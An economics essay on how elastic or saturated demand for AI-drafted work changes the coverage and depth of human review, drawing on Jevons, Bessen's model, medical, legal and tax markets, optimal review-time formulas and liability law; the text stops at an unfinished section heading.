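# How Elastic or Saturated Demand Affects Human Review of AI Work

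## Elastic demand, saturated demand and review per decision

When AI makes a kind of work cheaper, organisations may want much more of it or about as much as before. Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand. It matters for oversight because people still check at least part of what AI systems produce in most serious uses, and the supply of qualified checkers does not grow just because output does. It remains an open question whether strongly growing demand leads organisations to check each piece of work less, and whether that differs from ordinary cost-cutting.

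A software team whose programmers used to write 100 code changes a week might now produce 1,000 with AI drafting, and the same colleagues must still read each change before it goes into the product. These numbers are invented, but real teams face this situation. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (changes submitted for checking) a month on the code-hosting site GitHub. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company for 28 months and found that the volume of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half.

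The team could hire reviewers, let changes queue, hand some checking to software, submit fewer changes, or give each change less attention. Its choice will depend partly on why people want 1,000 changes.

### Elastic demand, saturated demand and full price

The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity wanted when the price falls by one percent. (Some economists put a minus sign in front, since price and quantity move in opposite directions.)

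Demand is elastic when ε is above 1. Suppose a company pays $100 for a code change and orders 1,000 a month. If the price falls 10%, to $90, and orders rise 20%, to 1,200, then ε is 2 and monthly spending rises from $100,000 to $108,000.

Demand is saturated when it barely grows as the price falls, so ε is near 0. For example, an accountant prepares 500 tax returns at $200 each. When the price falls 10%, to $180, demand rises 1%, to 505 returns. ε is therefore 0.1, and spending drops from $100,000 to $90,900.

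Demand for the same product can go from elastic to saturated. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, explains this by the different values that people put on different uses. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its buyer, and cloth for draperies is worth much less. While cloth is expensive, most possible uses are not worth the price, so a price cut brings in many new ones. Once cloth is cheap enough to meet most needs, another cut adds little. Demand for cotton cloth, steel and cars all saturated in this way. A product's elasticity therefore holds only at a particular price and time, and it would be a mistake to call demand for software permanently elastic.

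Small differences in ε have a large effect on quantity when the price falls a lot. If ε stayed constant, a fall to one tenth of the old price would multiply the quantity by 10 to the power ε, which is about 1.26 at ε = 0.1, 10 at ε = 1 and 100 at ε = 2.

The full price to a buyer also includes waiting time and effort, on top of the money price. Say a sales department wants a small internal tool. The programmers charge its budget $200, and its staff spend four hours explaining and waiting, worth $50 an hour, so the full price is $400. If AI cuts the charge to $20, the money price falls 90% but the full price falls only 45%, to $220.

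Review time adds to the full price. If the cheaper tool now sits in a review queue that takes the department two more hours, the full price rises back to $320. Slow review holds demand down, so speeding it up can raise volume even if the money price stays the same. Bessen similarly notes that technology can raise demand through quicker delivery as well as lower prices. Demand for a service that is free to its users can also be elastic in this sense, because they still spend time waiting.

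### What Jevons observed about coal

The idea that efficiency can increase the use of a resource goes back to *The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He described the widespread hope that better engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer as "wholly a confusion of ideas".

He calculates the coal an industry burns as the number of works times the average amount each one burns. He argues that if a blast furnace needs less coal to make the same amount of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of pig iron then falls and demand for it grows, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. In Scotland, the coal burned per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. These figures do not separate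 the effect of cheaper iron from everything else that was raising demand for it at the time.

Jevons did not apply the argument to household coal, which was about a third of the total. He thought most of the coal that families saved would remain for later generations. He had thrift in mind, so this is only a loose precedent for saturated demand, but it shows that he never meant the argument to cover every use.

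Later writers separated two outcomes that people often run together. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines the rebound from an efficiency gain as

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving).

Suppose an improvement would cut the use of a fuel from 100 tons to 50 if nobody changed their habits. If use falls only to 80, the saving is 20 tons out of a potential 50, and the rebound is 60%. This is a partial rebound, because total use still falls. If use rises to 110, the saving is −10 tons and the rebound is 120%. Only a rise in total use is a Jevons effect. Economists have not settled how often this happens, even for energy, where they have studied it longest. Stern reports estimates from negative rebound to well over 100%, with some recent models near 100%.

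If efficiency rises by 1%, the resource is the whole cost of the product, and buyers receive the whole saving, then the price falls by 1% and the quantity demanded rises by ε percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Each unit needs 1% less of the resource, so total use changes by about ε − 1 percent. Bessen derives this expression for labour, and Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, likewise place the Jevons effect where demand is elastic. The result depends on the assumptions. If drafting makes up only half of the full price of a code change, a 1% saving on drafting lowers the full price by half a percent, and total drafting effort grows only if ε is above 2.

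*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how extra demand for software might come from programs for one person, one situation or a temporary need, which were never worth writing at the old cost. It treats whether total demand will grow disproportionately as an empirical question that productivity gains alone cannot settle, and that seems right.

Jevons's argument about coal is also hard to apply to AI review because it concerns the resource that had become more efficient. In the software team, that resource is drafting labour. The reviewer's time is a separate input and may be no more productive than before.

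### Total review, coverage and depth

Review per decision is the human checking that one output or decision receives. The decision may be a code change, the reading of a scan or a ruling on an insurance claim. Averaged over all outputs, review per decision is the product of two things. Coverage is the share of outputs that a human checks at all, and depth is the time and care that a checked output gets. Counting only the time:

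review per decision = coverage × depth

total review hours = number of decisions × coverage × depth

This is Jevons's multiplication again, with decisions in place of furnaces. Here is how it might go for the software team.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 100 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Depth (minutes per checked change) | 20 | 6 |
| Total review hours per week | 30 | 60 |
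| Review per decision (minutes) | 18 | 3.6 |

The reviewers spend twice as many hours on review, but the average change gets a fifth of the review time it used to get. They would need 300 hours to keep spending 18 minutes on each change. Review time per decision falls whenever review hours grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

Public talk about AI and jobs mostly concerns the total amount of work. The writer Cal Newport makes the usual argument that if one programmer can do the work of five, software becomes so cheap that demand for programmers might grow. "More work for radiologists" likewise refers to the hours spent on all scans, not the time spent on each one. If the number of scans doubled and reading hours rose by half, radiologists would be busier and hospitals would be hiring, but each scan would get a quarter less time. Bessen's account of employment depends on labour per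 unit going down. Weavers kept their jobs because demand for cloth grew faster than the labour in each yard shrank. Less labour per yard is fine if the cloth is just as good, but a shorter check may miss errors.

Coverage is much easier to measure than depth. An organisation can count the changes that a human approved, but an approval may follow an hour's reading or a single click. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that coding agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 human-checked pull requests a week, but that this number doesn't measure how deep the checks go. Researchers often use comments to estimate depth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses human review comments per line of code, which is a rough proxy because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong may write nothing.

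### Volume pressure, cost pressure and the hypothesis

An organisation can face two kinds of pressure to cut review. Cost pressure arises because cutting review saves money at a given volume of work. Volume pressure arises because review limits how much more work the organisation can do.

Before AI, the team had 100 changes a week and spent 18 minutes reviewing each, or 30 hours in total. If a reviewer's hour costs $80 and the team needs only those 100 changes, halving the review time saves $1,200 a week, and even abolishing review would save only $2,400. If AI can instead draft as many changes as anyone wants, and each additional one is worth $200 to the company, the reviewers' 30 hours are the limit. Halving the time per change then lets 100 more changes through each week, worth $20,000 before subtracting the cost of errors. The review budget therefore caps the gain under cost pressure,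 while the gain under volume pressure depends on how much unmet demand is waiting on review.

That suggests a hypothesis with four links. First, AI lowers the cost of producing a piece of work. Second, where demand is elastic, volume rises sharply. Third, reviewers become scarce, so an extra hour of review becomes more expensive and delays other work more. Fourth, the organisation reviews a smaller share of the work, reviews it in less depth, or both. If this is right, review per decision should fall further where demand is elastic than where it is saturated, other things being equal.

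Parts of the chain already have a theory behind them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a cost of automation that keeps falling and a cost of verification that stays tied to human time. Inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, human code review had already become the constraint in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, writes the last step as a formula for the share of outputs that get checked:

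share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κG)}

Here G is the volume of outputs, V is review capacity (the hours of qualified human checking available in a period), κ is the human time each check takes, and m is the share of checking that a machine can do. If m is 0.2 and capacity covers half of the human load, the share checked is 0.6. If the volume then doubles, the share falls to 0.4, but with m at 1 it would stay the same. Holding κ fixed amounts to assuming that reviewers who run short of time skip outputs rather than rush. Real reviewers can do either, and rushing is harder to see from outside.

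*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) goes further and argues that review exists in name only once volume persistently exceeds capacity, at least where capacity grows slowly and anyone can submit work easily.

The hypothesis can fail at any step. Demand may already be saturated, or waiting and effort may still hold it down. Elastic demand also raises total spending, and some of that money can pay for reviewers, whereas a business whose sales have stopped growing may have less to spend on them. Software may also do some of the checking. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes a Jevons effect for evaluation itself, in which a firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions could have software evaluate all of them. Review coverage does not always fall as the hypothesis predicts. In the public projects used in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent-written pull requests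 that nobody reviewed fell from over half to roughly 12%. Thinner review would not prove the hypothesis either, since cost pressure can cause it without any growth in volume.

Gan states that checking a lower share of outputs does not necessarily make them less reliable. Suppose one in ten of the team's old changes had a serious fault and review caught 80% of them, so that two faults slipped through per 100 changes. If only one AI-drafted change in 100 is faulty, a quick review that catches 30% of faults lets through 0.7 per 100. Each change is safer despite much less checking. But if the team now makes 1,000 changes a week instead of 100, seven faults reach the product each week instead of two. Reliability has improved per change but worsened per week.

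Review can help people understand work as well as catch faults in it. Bodkin and colleagues want the people responsible for AI-written work to understand it, and regard approval without comprehension as meaningless. A more reliable system needs less checking for errors, but its reliability does not give anyone that understanding.

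## How a fall in cost becomes a rise in volume

Bessen's model of how demand for a product goes from elastic to saturated is a useful starting point for asking where AI will multiply the work people have to check.

### Bessen's model

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, starts with a textile industry in which labour is the only cost. A worker makes A yards of cloth an hour and earns a wage of w. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of the labour in each yard:

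p = w/A

At that price people want D(p) yards, so the hours of labour the industry needs are

L = D(p)/A

A 1% rise in A therefore changes employment by about ε − 1 percent, so employment grows only if ε is above 1. The two equations combine into L = p × D(p)/w, which is total spending on cloth divided by the wage. If wages stay the same, the industry employs more people only when customers spend more on cloth in total.

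The change in ε comes from the different values that buyers put on different uses. If F(p) is the share of possible uses worth less than the price p, buyers pay for the rest, so demand is 1 − F(p). With wages constant,

ε = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p))

where f(p) measures how densely uses cluster around the price. At a high price 1 − F(p) is small, which tends to make ε large. As p falls towards zero, so does ε.

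Here is an invented example with 100 possible uses, whose values run evenly from $0 to $100, and a wage of $40 an hour.

| Price | Output per hour | Uses bought | Hours of labour | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| $50 | 0.8 | 50 | 62.5 | 1 |
| $20 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 0.25 |
| $10 | 4 | 90 | 22.5 | 0.11 |

Halving the price from $80 to $40 would triple the number of uses, from 20 to 60, while halving it from $20 to $10 would increase uses by only an eighth. Bessen proves that several common distributions (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform) give elastic demand above some price and inelastic demand below it. With such demand, employment rises and then falls as productivity improves.

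Reviewers can have more to check even as an industry loses jobs, because their workload depends on the number of outputs, which keeps growing after employment has peaked. Between $50 and $20 in the table, production labour falls by 36% while output rises by 60%.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen fitted this model to American consumption of three products, assuming a lognormal spread of values, and calculated the elasticity at each end of the data.

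| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen notes that in the early nineteenth century the average adult had a single set of clothes. Over that century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies that the labour used to make it more than tripled. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in American broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, partly because of imports.

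Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough". They come from a fitted curve rather than separate measurements, and the model leaves out substitutes, trade and the business cycle. The curve fits very closely, but a smooth curve will often fit a series that moves mostly in one direction for a century. Rising incomes also helped people buy more, though prices changed far more than incomes did. From 1810 to 2011, real income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. The overall fall in the elasticities, from well above 1 to well below 1, is more trustworthy than any single number in the table.

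### Telling which state an application is in

If total spending rises after a price falls, that suggests demand is elastic. But spending also changes with incomes and quality, and the figures arrive after the extra work does, so anyone planning review capacity needs to guess the elasticity beforehand.

Unmet need is the obvious sign of elastic demand. Waiting lists and refused requests suggest that the current price or a shortage of staff is keeping people out. Bessen expects elastic demand where a technology meets large unmet needs among people with varied uses for it. But a need becomes demand only if someone is willing to spend the money or time still required after the price falls.

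The model holds the spread of values fixed as the price changes, but a new technology can add uses that nobody had thought of, and demand that looked saturated may then grow again. Saturated demand for today's product is therefore a poor guide to demand for the next one. Bessen points out that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed the major new applications.

Demand depends on the full price of a service, which includes the value of the user's time as well as the fee. HIT Consultant reports a Harvard Medical School estimate that an average American doctor's visit took 121 minutes including travel, with only 20 of those minutes spent with the doctor. The patient's time was worth $43 and the out-of-pocket payment was $32, for a full price of $75. Eliminating the payment would cut the full price by 43%. Keeping the payment but eliminating all the time except the 20 minutes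 with the doctor would cut it by about 48%. Roads are a stronger case, because driving on a free road mainly takes time and fuel. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites research by Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner in which traffic on urban interstate highways grew almost one-for-one with new capacity.

The effect on volume also depends on who pays and whether the saving reaches them. Bessen assumes, in the equation p = w/A, that competition passes the whole saving on to the buyer. Birjandi and Zadeh report in ProMarket (2026) that law firms' revenue rose 13% and their net income 17% in 2024, while AI was shortening tasks. If clients' bills stay the same, clients have no lower price to respond to, although faster delivery may still bring in work.

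Something other than demand may limit volume first. Making scan reports and legal briefs cheaper doesn't add scanners or court time, for example. Review itself may also be the limit. If AI drafting has become cheap and volume has hardly moved, people may already have all they want, or their requests may be waiting for a reviewer. A long queue suggests that demand is still there.

### Medicine

The best experimental evidence on how patients respond to price changes suggests that demand for medical care is inelastic, though people often describe it as elastic and the growth in imaging seems to support them.

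*Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (Manning, Newhouse and colleagues, 1987) reports the results of the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. Earlier estimates of ε had ranged from about 0.1 to 2.1. Ordinary data on insurance and medical care are hard to interpret because people who expect to be ill choose better insurance. The researchers avoided this problem by assigning families to insurance plans at random. They enrolled 5,809 people at six American sites in plans that charged patients 0, 25, 50 or 95% of their bills, up to a yearly limit of at most $1,000 per family.

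People with free care used about one and a half times as much care as those who paid 95% of the cost. The researchers estimated the elasticity at about 0.2, and three methods gave values between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, halving the price raises use by only about 15%.

Later studies also find that demand for medical care is inelastic with respect to its money price. Ellis, Martins and Zhu (2017), in *Health care demand elasticities by type of service*, used the records of 73 large American employers to estimate an elasticity of 0.44 overall and 0.02 for prevention. *Impacts of cost-sharing rate increment on the expenditure of outpatient care*, a study of older adults in Japan, gives 0.11 to 0.15.

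Medical care has grown partly because patients' bills leave out most of its cost. By 1984 insurance and public programmes had reduced the share that American patients paid for hospital care to 9%, so a saving of $100 would have taken about $9 off the patient's bill. Saving time may matter more to patients. In Sweden, according to Patient Care Online (2026), 45 to 46% of young adults' online consultations replaced a visit in person, and the rest were additional use. Calculating an elasticity from these figures would require knowing how far the full price, including time, fell.

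The RAND data give little support to the waiting-time explanation, though they cover only six sites, too few to settle the question. Waits for a non-urgent appointment ranged from 4.1 days in Seattle to 25 days in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, but families responded to insurance in much the same way at all six sites. Fitchburg also had the fewest doctors per head, yet its spending per person was the second highest. Manning and colleagues suggest that patients may have avoided the wait through emergency rooms and hospital admissions.

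Doctors and hospitals also decide how much care people get, and they respond to the fees they receive. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) studied a 1997 change to the regions that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, uses to adjust its payments. Where payment rates rose by 2%, doctors provided on average 3% more care, and the response was much stronger for elective procedures such as cataract surgery. If AI lowers a clinic's cost per procedure and the insurer keeps paying the same fee, the clinic's margin grows much as it would if the fee rose.

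An experiment with a few thousand people is also too small to change local hospitals. Finkelstein (2007), in *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance*, estimates that the introduction of Medicare in 1965 raised hospital spending more than six times as much as evidence from individuals would have predicted. Finkelstein suggests that a market-wide change makes it worthwhile for new hospitals to open and for existing ones to adopt new styles of practice.

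New treatments probably account for most of the long-run growth. Real medical spending in the United States rose sevenfold between 1950 and 1984. Manning and colleagues calculate that wider insurance explains perhaps a tenth of the increase, and that rising incomes explain little more. They argue that much of the rest came from treatments that did not exist in 1950, such as dialysis for kidney failure.

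So "elastic" is a poor label for medicine as a whole. An AI tool that makes scan reports cheaper for a hospital changes incentives for the hospital and its doctors, and the RAND figure is little help in predicting how they will respond. It is more relevant to an AI service that patients pay for themselves, unless the service also saves them the trip.

### Law, consulting and tax

Large unmet need is easiest to show in law. Chang cites the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States and found that low-income Americans received no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The organisations it funds turn away 49% of nearly two million requests a year. Businesses might also want more legal work. A company that now sends only its most valuable contracts to a lawyer could send all of them. Chang adds that earlier tools led lawyers to do more work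 on each case. They researched more thoroughly after computerised research arrived in 1973, and electronic discovery led them to review larger sets of documents.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, similarly expects lower prices to enlarge the markets for legal, consulting and financial services, according to *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026).

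However, the 92% figure measures need, and Chang accepts that a family in poverty may be unable to pay even if a lawyer's rate falls from $250 an hour to $25. The extra demand would have to come through legal aid groups with fixed budgets. If AI cut the labour cost of defending a tenant by 80%, a clinic could take five clients for what it now spends on one.

This example doesn't quite support Chang's conclusion that the total demand for legal labour would grow. With a fixed budget, ε is exactly 1, so the clinic handles five times as many cases in the same total hours, unless its funders give it more money. But the number of filings that a supervising lawyer should check still grows fivefold.

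Demand for economic consulting in lawsuits looks more limited. Birjandi and Zadeh argue that clients in a major dispute choose the expert with the best record in court and care less about the fee. The number of expert reports depends largely on the number of disputes. As evidence that AI is replacing staff, they point to Charles River Associates, where the number of consultants fell 5.8% in the 2024 financial year while revenue per consultant rose from about $621,000 to $727,000. Those figures imply that total revenue grew by about 10%, so they don't show that the market has stopped growing. Birjandi and Zadeh also describe possible new work, such as screening thousands of retirement plans for excessive fees, but leave open whether it will make up for the labour saved on each case.

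Birjandi and Zadeh also describe how cost pressure could lead firms to cut human review even without a surge in volume. Consulting firms have a second economist rebuild every substantive analysis from scratch before it leaves the firm. Birjandi and Zadeh expect AI agents to take over most of this work, with a senior economist validating the result, and estimate a saving of 85 to 95% on a job that now takes 10 to 20 hours.

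Tax work splits in a similar way. Most people file one return a year however cheap it becomes, so demand for returns is probably saturated. Tax firms also plan to sell more forecasting and advice, according to Thomson Reuters Institute research cited in *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*. A business that paid for advice once a year might want it every month if it were cheap enough. Returns and advice are therefore more usefully classified separately than together as "tax".

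### The charge of selective use

*The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* discusses a dispute between David Oks and Clay Wren. Oks argued that demand for most of what people produce is much more elastic than we recognise. Wren replied that the Jevons effect is real for some kinds of output but "cherry-picked as a general principle". He wrote that software suits the argument because it has so many uses, whereas legal document review and tax preparation are bounded markets in which higher productivity leads fairly directly to job cuts.

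The essay answers that companies will use AI to sell new products as well as to make the old ones more cheaply. One example is the law firm A&O Shearman's contract-drafting tool, which hundreds of firms already use. This shows demand for the tool, but not that the total amount of legal work has grown, because the tool may have replaced other work. The essay also relies on surveys of chief executives about hiring, and these partly record intentions.

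Cash machines, the favourite historical example, are also weaker evidence than they seem. Chang, drawing on Bessen's earlier work, reports that the machines cut the tellers in a bank branch from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43%. Multiplying these figures gives about 7% fewer tellers, so the rise in total employment that Chang also reports must depend on other branches or other years. Angelo writes that cash machines did not expand teller employment in the long run. The findings Chang cites on energy are cautious too. A 2016 review put the typical rebound for households and firms between 20 and 40%, and a 2007 British report concluded that rebounds above 100% may be rare.

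I think Wren is right about the general principle. The best reply is to drop that principle and keep Bessen's condition, under which the effect should appear where many valuable uses are still too expensive. It is fine to apply the effect only to some markets if we pick them before seeing the result, since calling a market elastic because it grew, or saturated because it didn't, would explain nothing.

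The argument over whether ε is above 1 can also distract from the growth in volume that reviewers face. If ε were a constant 0.5 and the price fell to a tenth, total spending would fall by about two thirds, but people would want about 3.2 times as many outputs. Reviewers would then have about three times as much to check, even though there would be no Jevons effect on production labour.

### Elasticity changes as a market fills

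Elasticity can vary substantially with the price range, even within one experiment. In the RAND results, the elasticity for outpatient care was 0.31 when patients' share of the bill moved between 25 and 95%, and 0.17 when their share moved between 0 and 25%. For hospital care, the elasticity was slightly lower in the higher range, at 0.14 compared with 0.17.

Bessen limits the forecast for AI to ten or twenty years partly for this reason. Demand for many financial and health services may be highly elastic today, but if AI quickly makes them cheaper or better, the elasticity will fall and employment may decline as it did in textiles. That took most of two centuries in cotton. In the invented example above, a price cut from $80 to $10 lowers ε from 4 to 0.11, and AI could deliver a cut of that size much sooner. An organisation that measures its demand during the first price cut and sets its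 review staffing by that number could hire for a surge that is already ending. It could also have too few reviewers if someone finds a new use and demand rises again.

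## When cutting review pays, and who bears the errors

As AI makes drafting cheaper, review becomes a larger share of a decision's cost, even if reviewers work as before. Suppose an organisation spends $80 producing a decision and $20 reviewing it, and competition keeps the price equal to the total cost of $100. If AI cuts the production cost to $8, the total falls to $28, and review's share rises from 20% to 71%.

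### Review as a share of cost

If review per decision stays the same, the fall in price from $100 to $28 multiplies volume by (100 ÷ 28)^ε, and total review hours grow by the same factor. If the organisation then halves its review to $10 per decision, the price falls again, from $28 to $18.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume after AI, with review unchanged | 12.8 times | 1.29 times |
| Further change in volume when review is halved | 2.42 times | 1.09 times |
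| Change in total review hours from the halving | up 21% | down 45% |

In the elastic market, reviewers end up with more work than before the cut, although each decision gets half the attention. The cut lowers the price so much because drafting is now cheap. Before AI, halving review would have lowered the price by only 10%, from $100 to $90. By the same arithmetic as for drafting labour, a small cut in review time per decision raises total review hours only if ε is above 1 divided by review's share of the price. This threshold was 5 before AI and is 1.4 afterwards.

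Review also limits how much AI can save. Even if drafting were free, the price in the example couldn't fall below $20 without a change in review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every output, review time alone caps the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 3.6 times. If the expert also redoes the work that fails, the speedup drops to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. A better model would fail less often and get closer to the cap, but only quicker review can raise it.

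### An organisation that pays for its own errors

The example has so far left out the cost of errors. Including it raises a serious objection to the idea that elastic demand thins out review.

Consider an organisation that bears every loss its errors cause. Let w be the price of an hour of reviewer time, π the chance that a draft contains an error, and K the loss if the error gets through. Let κ measure how effective review is, so that after h hours the chance of a remaining error is πe^(−κh). Early minutes catch a lot and later ones catch less. The cost of review and errors together is

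wh + Kπe^(−κh)

per decision. Another minute of review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than it costs, which gives a best review time of

h* = (1/κ) ln(κKπ ÷ w)

or zero if κKπ is below w. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive this rule for AI-assisted work, with the delay to other tasks as the price of reviewer time. Lijo gets a rule of the same form from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects.

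Neither volume nor ε appears in the formula. If eight minutes of review is worthwhile for one decision, it is worthwhile for each of a thousand similar decisions. This holds whatever the shape of the detection curve, because multiplying the cost per decision by the number of decisions doesn't change the best review time.

The example fits the formula if w is $150, κ is 6 per hour, π is 0.1 and an error costs $556. The best review then takes 8 minutes, costs $20 and leaves an expected loss of $25. Halving the review time saves $10 but adds $12.30 in expected losses. If the organisation compensates the people it harms and includes this in its price, the price rises from $53 to $55.30. At ε = 2, volume then falls by 8%, whereas the table shows it growing 2.42-fold because the price there leaves out the cost of errors.

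Review may also get shorter because the AI makes fewer errors, so a fall in review time is not in itself evidence of neglect. Suppose an error costs $10,000. The best review takes 37 minutes when one draft in ten has an error, and 14 minutes when one in a hundred does. In both cases, 0.25% of decisions still contain an error after review. As Lijo points out, a reviewer who always chooses the best review time lets errors through at a constant rate as the AI improves, until the AI is good enough that checking costs more than it saves.

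Review can also become too short because people trust the AI too much. A reviewer who believes that one draft in a hundred is wrong, when the real figure is one in ten, spends 14 minutes instead of 37. This saves $58 of reviewer time but adds $225 in expected losses. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief against company filings. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Because the reviewer was an AI, the result isn't direct evidence about people. It also only partly supports the formula, since the reviewer tended to check everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually. But over-trust is a rival explanation for thin review in any market, elastic or saturated.

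### Scarce reviewers

Volume can still affect review through w, which rises when reviewers are scarce. For the decision with a $10,000 error, the best review time falls as follows.

| Price of a reviewer hour | Best review time | Decisions with a surviving error |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 37 minutes | 0.25% |
| $300 | 30 minutes | 0.5% |
| $600 | 23 minutes | 1% |

Each doubling of the price of reviewer time cuts review by 7 minutes. The same cut reduces review of the decision with a $556 error from 8 minutes to 1, and that decision gets no review if reviewer time costs more than $334 an hour. Scarcity of reviewer time should therefore show up first in low-stakes work, and someone who studies only high-stakes decisions might miss most of it.

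To see how much the elasticity of demand matters, suppose the organisation bears all losses and includes them in its price. Before AI, that price is $125, made up of $80 for production, $20 for review and $25 for expected losses. Suppose also that the total number of reviewer hours is fixed and that AI drafts contain errors as often as human drafts did. The price of reviewer time then rises until the hours organisations want match the hours available.

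| | Before AI | After AI, ε = 0.2 | After AI, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 | 1.18 | 3.98 |
| Price of a reviewer hour | $150 | $169 | $273 |
| Review per decision | 8 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Expected loss per decision | $25 | $28 | $46 |

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, and it appears even though the organisation pays for every error. Review time per decision falls by 75% with elastic demand and by 15% with saturated demand. But this result depends on a fixed supply of reviewer hours. If the organisation could hire as many reviewers as it liked at $150 an hour, each decision would keep its 8 minutes of review in both markets. Elastic demand alone is therefore not enough to reduce review per decision, and how quickly the supply of reviewers can grow is just as important.

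A law or a contract may also fix the review time. If every decision must get 8 minutes and total review hours are fixed, volume cannot grow, however cheap drafting becomes. The price has to stay at $125 to hold demand at its old level, so at both elasticities reviewers' pay rises to $690 an hour and they collect the whole $72 that AI saves on each decision. If the organisation can't raise pay, people wait or go without. Steady review times can therefore hide strong volume pressure. In radiology, where a doctor normally has to read each scan, higher pay and longer waits may be better signs of scarcity than review time.

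### Losses that fall on other people

Organisations often don't pay for all the harm that their errors cause. If an organisation bears only part of the loss, that part replaces K in the formula. Bearing half the loss shortens the best review by 7 minutes, as doubling w would. The formula still doesn't include ε, so when others bear the losses, review should be just as short in a saturated market as in an elastic one. Elasticity instead changes how many decisions go out with losses that the organisation doesn't fully bear.

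Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains why this number matters separately. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay for an accident only if they failed to take due care. Drivers who always take due care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how much to drive, and they drive too much even though they drive carefully. Taxi firms' fares also leave out these accident losses, so passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they have reason to take care and to limit their driving.

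Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, puts the argument into a short model. Let x be the cost of care per act, p(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm it does, z the number of acts and b(z) their total benefit. Society wants to maximise

b(z) − z(x + p(x)H)

The best level of care, x*, minimises x + p(x)H and doesn't depend on z, which is the earlier result about review time in another form. But under negligence, an injurer who takes due care isn't liable for the expected harm p(x*)H, so they maximise b(z) − zx* and keep going until one more act is worth only x*.

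Suppose each decision in the example gets the full 8 minutes of review, and strangers bear the remaining $25 of expected losses. Each decision then sells for $28 but costs society $53. People buy every decision worth more than $28 to them, including those worth less than $53. These make up 72% of purchases at ε = 2 and 12% at ε = 0.2. Checking the quality of each review would not reveal the problem in either market.

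Cutting review makes this worse. If the organisation halves its review, the expected loss per decision to strangers rises by 49%. Volume also grows, so their total losses multiply by 3.6 in the elastic market and by 1.6 in the saturated one.

Unlike strangers, customers who understand a risk can take it into account when deciding how much to buy. In Shavell's example of food poisoning in restaurants, diners who know the risk eat out the right amount, while those who underestimate it eat out too often. If restaurants aren't liable and diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that takes more care can't charge more for it, because diners can't tell it apart from the others. Buyers of AI-drafted reports probably often know only the average risk too, since they seldom see how long anyone spent checking.

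Courts face a similar problem, because a negligence standard can't easily cover behaviour that they can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the mirror. The depth of a review is just as hard to observe, so negligence rules may protect coverage better than depth. Strict liability would avoid the problem, but courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) opposes that restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

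Handling more decisions can also reduce the share of losses that an organisation bears. Shavell discusses injurers who can't pay for all the harm they do. A small firm that uses AI to handle 12.8 times as many decisions with the same assets may become one of them, particularly if one fault in its system affects many decisions at once. It would then have less reason to check each decision.

Harm may also go uncounted. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that if customers, auditors or other teams have to deal with the errors, using AI looks cheaper than it is, because the organisation measures the time saved but not the repair work caused elsewhere. This can happen within one company when one department's budget pays for drafting and another's pays for repairs.

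### Why leaving AI work unchecked can be rational

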